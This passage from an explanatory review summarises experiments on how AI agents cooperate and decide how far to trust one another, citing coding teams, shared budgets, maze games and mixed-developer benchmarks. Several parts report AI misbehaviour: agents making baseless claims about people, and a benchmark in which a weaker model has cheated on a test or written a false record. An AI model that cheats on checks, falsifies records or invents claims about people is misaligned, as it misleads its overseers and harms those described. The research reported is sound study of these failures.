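|---|---|---|
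| One agent alone | 24.1* | 12.4* |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3* |
| Named safety lead | 26.4* | 1.5 |
| Written safety specification | 15.2* | 5.3* |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8* | 8.5* |

The safety lead was one of the coders, who was responsible for the whole program's safety and allowed to change anyone's code. On the sepsis task, naming a lead closed the entire gap. On the news task, a lead alone made almost no difference, and the team came close to the single agent only when it had both a lead and a written specification. Neither having agents review each other's work nor telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety reliably helped on either task.

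Much of this resembles role clarity in human teams. It also resembles the night of the Manchester bombing, when senior officers assumed that checking was somebody else's job. But the agents may not have trusted each other to check. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that staying within an assigned task can be sensible, because agents that exceed their instructions cause other problems. Testing, discovering and fixing problems statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task but 16% on the news task, where the link was not statistically significant.

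The agents in that study shared one goal, but agents that meet as strangers will more often serve different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies such agents. In one of its four settings, agents working for different researchers share a computing budget too small for all their jobs. When each person had their own agent, teams completed work worth 30% of the best possible total with Claude Opus 5 and 12% with Sonnet 5. A single agent serving everyone reached 64% with Opus 5 and 32% with Sonnet 5. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

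A team lead helped with the budget but not when agents arranged a group meal or trip. In those tasks, one person had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish, and another agent often placed the order before reading the message about it. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases with a lead in charge of ordering, 47% succeeded, about the same as with no change (46%). Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised this to 73%. Many of these agents needed a different remedy from a team lead because they had failed to see a message, not because they distrusted it.

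They did sometimes have grounds for distrust. In more than half of the Claude teams' runs in this setting, at least one agent made a claim about a person that it had no basis for. This figure is uncertain because another Claude model identified the claims, and nobody compared its judgements with a human's.

### When the agents are strangers

None of these experiments shows whether an agent relies on an unfamiliar agent from another developer by the right amount. In Chu and Huang's experiment, the partner is a set of stated probabilities, and in Chen's it is a script whose record builds up over many games. The group studies report results for teams running on one model at a time, as does *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), which tested eight models in groups of ten identical agents.

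The first decision in each of Chu and Huang's scenarios comes closest to trust without shared history, because the model has not yet worked with the partner. In the scenarios about testing a partner before work began, the models got 28% of first decisions wrong, compared with 10% and 4% at the later stages. But the models knew the odds even then. A buyer's agent that has to estimate the odds from references the supplier picked, as with Birch, may start with an estimate that is too high. It could then rely on a bad supplier even if its decisions were perfect given that estimate.

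Working out what a partner can do also takes time. In a cooking game described in *NestRL* (2026), a language-model agent did well from the start with partners that could make every recipe. When partners could make only some recipes, its success rate rose from 16% to 46% over repeated rounds with the same partner. An agent that meets a supplier only once doesn't have repeated rounds to learn from.

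Few experiments pair models from different developers, and those that do mostly measure whether the agents succeed together. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) had pairs of agents solve small mazes by conversation. Each agent saw about half of the maze, both had to agree on every move, and they started with no shared way of describing positions. The researchers tested 32 models alone and with copies of themselves. They also tested mixed pairs, using a selection of models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

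Most models did much worse at solving mazes with a copy of themselves than alone. In one conversation, a Grok 3 agent gave positions as row then column, and its copy read them as column then row. So even agents with the same training can misunderstand each other when they first meet. In mixed pairs, results depended heavily on which agent spoke first. Stronger models tended to begin by defining their terms, and letting a strong model start the conversation before a weaker one took over closed much of the gap. This approach is useful for agents that have just met, but they may not know which of them is stronger. A failed maze also doesn't show whether an agent trusted a wrong suggestion too readily, rejected a right one or misread it.

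*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tested groups of six agents, combining models from two developers, in a game where everyone risks losing out unless the group contributes enough. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.20 succeeded every time, while groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B succeeded 9% of the time. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was combined with Qwen3-235B, the success rate rose from 23% with one Claude agent to 100% with five. How much an agent should trust the others may therefore depend on which models they run on, which an agent card need not disclose. But contributing to a shared fund is a poor measure of trust, because an agent may contribute regardless of what it expects the others to contribute.

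In one test by Zhou and colleagues, the four peers ran on models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. Judging the peers' records helped less in this test than when three of them were deliberately wrong. GPT-5.2, for example, improved from 85.6% to 86.7% on the general-knowledge questions when it saw only the peers' answers, a gain of one correct answer out of 90. The best peer was also far more capable than the others, so telling them apart was probably easier than choosing between two competent suppliers.

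*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026), the largest test with mixed teams, placed 19 models in small teams with a scripted teammate and partners from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. In one group of tasks that bears directly on reliance, a model takes over from a weaker one that has cheated on a test or written a false record. The new model has to check the work, repair it and tell the team. Gemini 4 Argon passed 98% of these tasks and GPT-6.1 Sol 89%, but Claude Opus 5.5 passed only 64%, although it could solve the underlying problems alone.

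Some of the failures probably come from accepting bad work, but a model could also fail by finding the problem and not reporting it. The inherited work was always faulty, so a model that distrusted everything it received would have an advantage. Wu and colleagues ran an easier version for comparison, but the model started that task itself instead of taking over sound work, so their results can show that a model trusts a predecessor too much but not that it trusts one too little.
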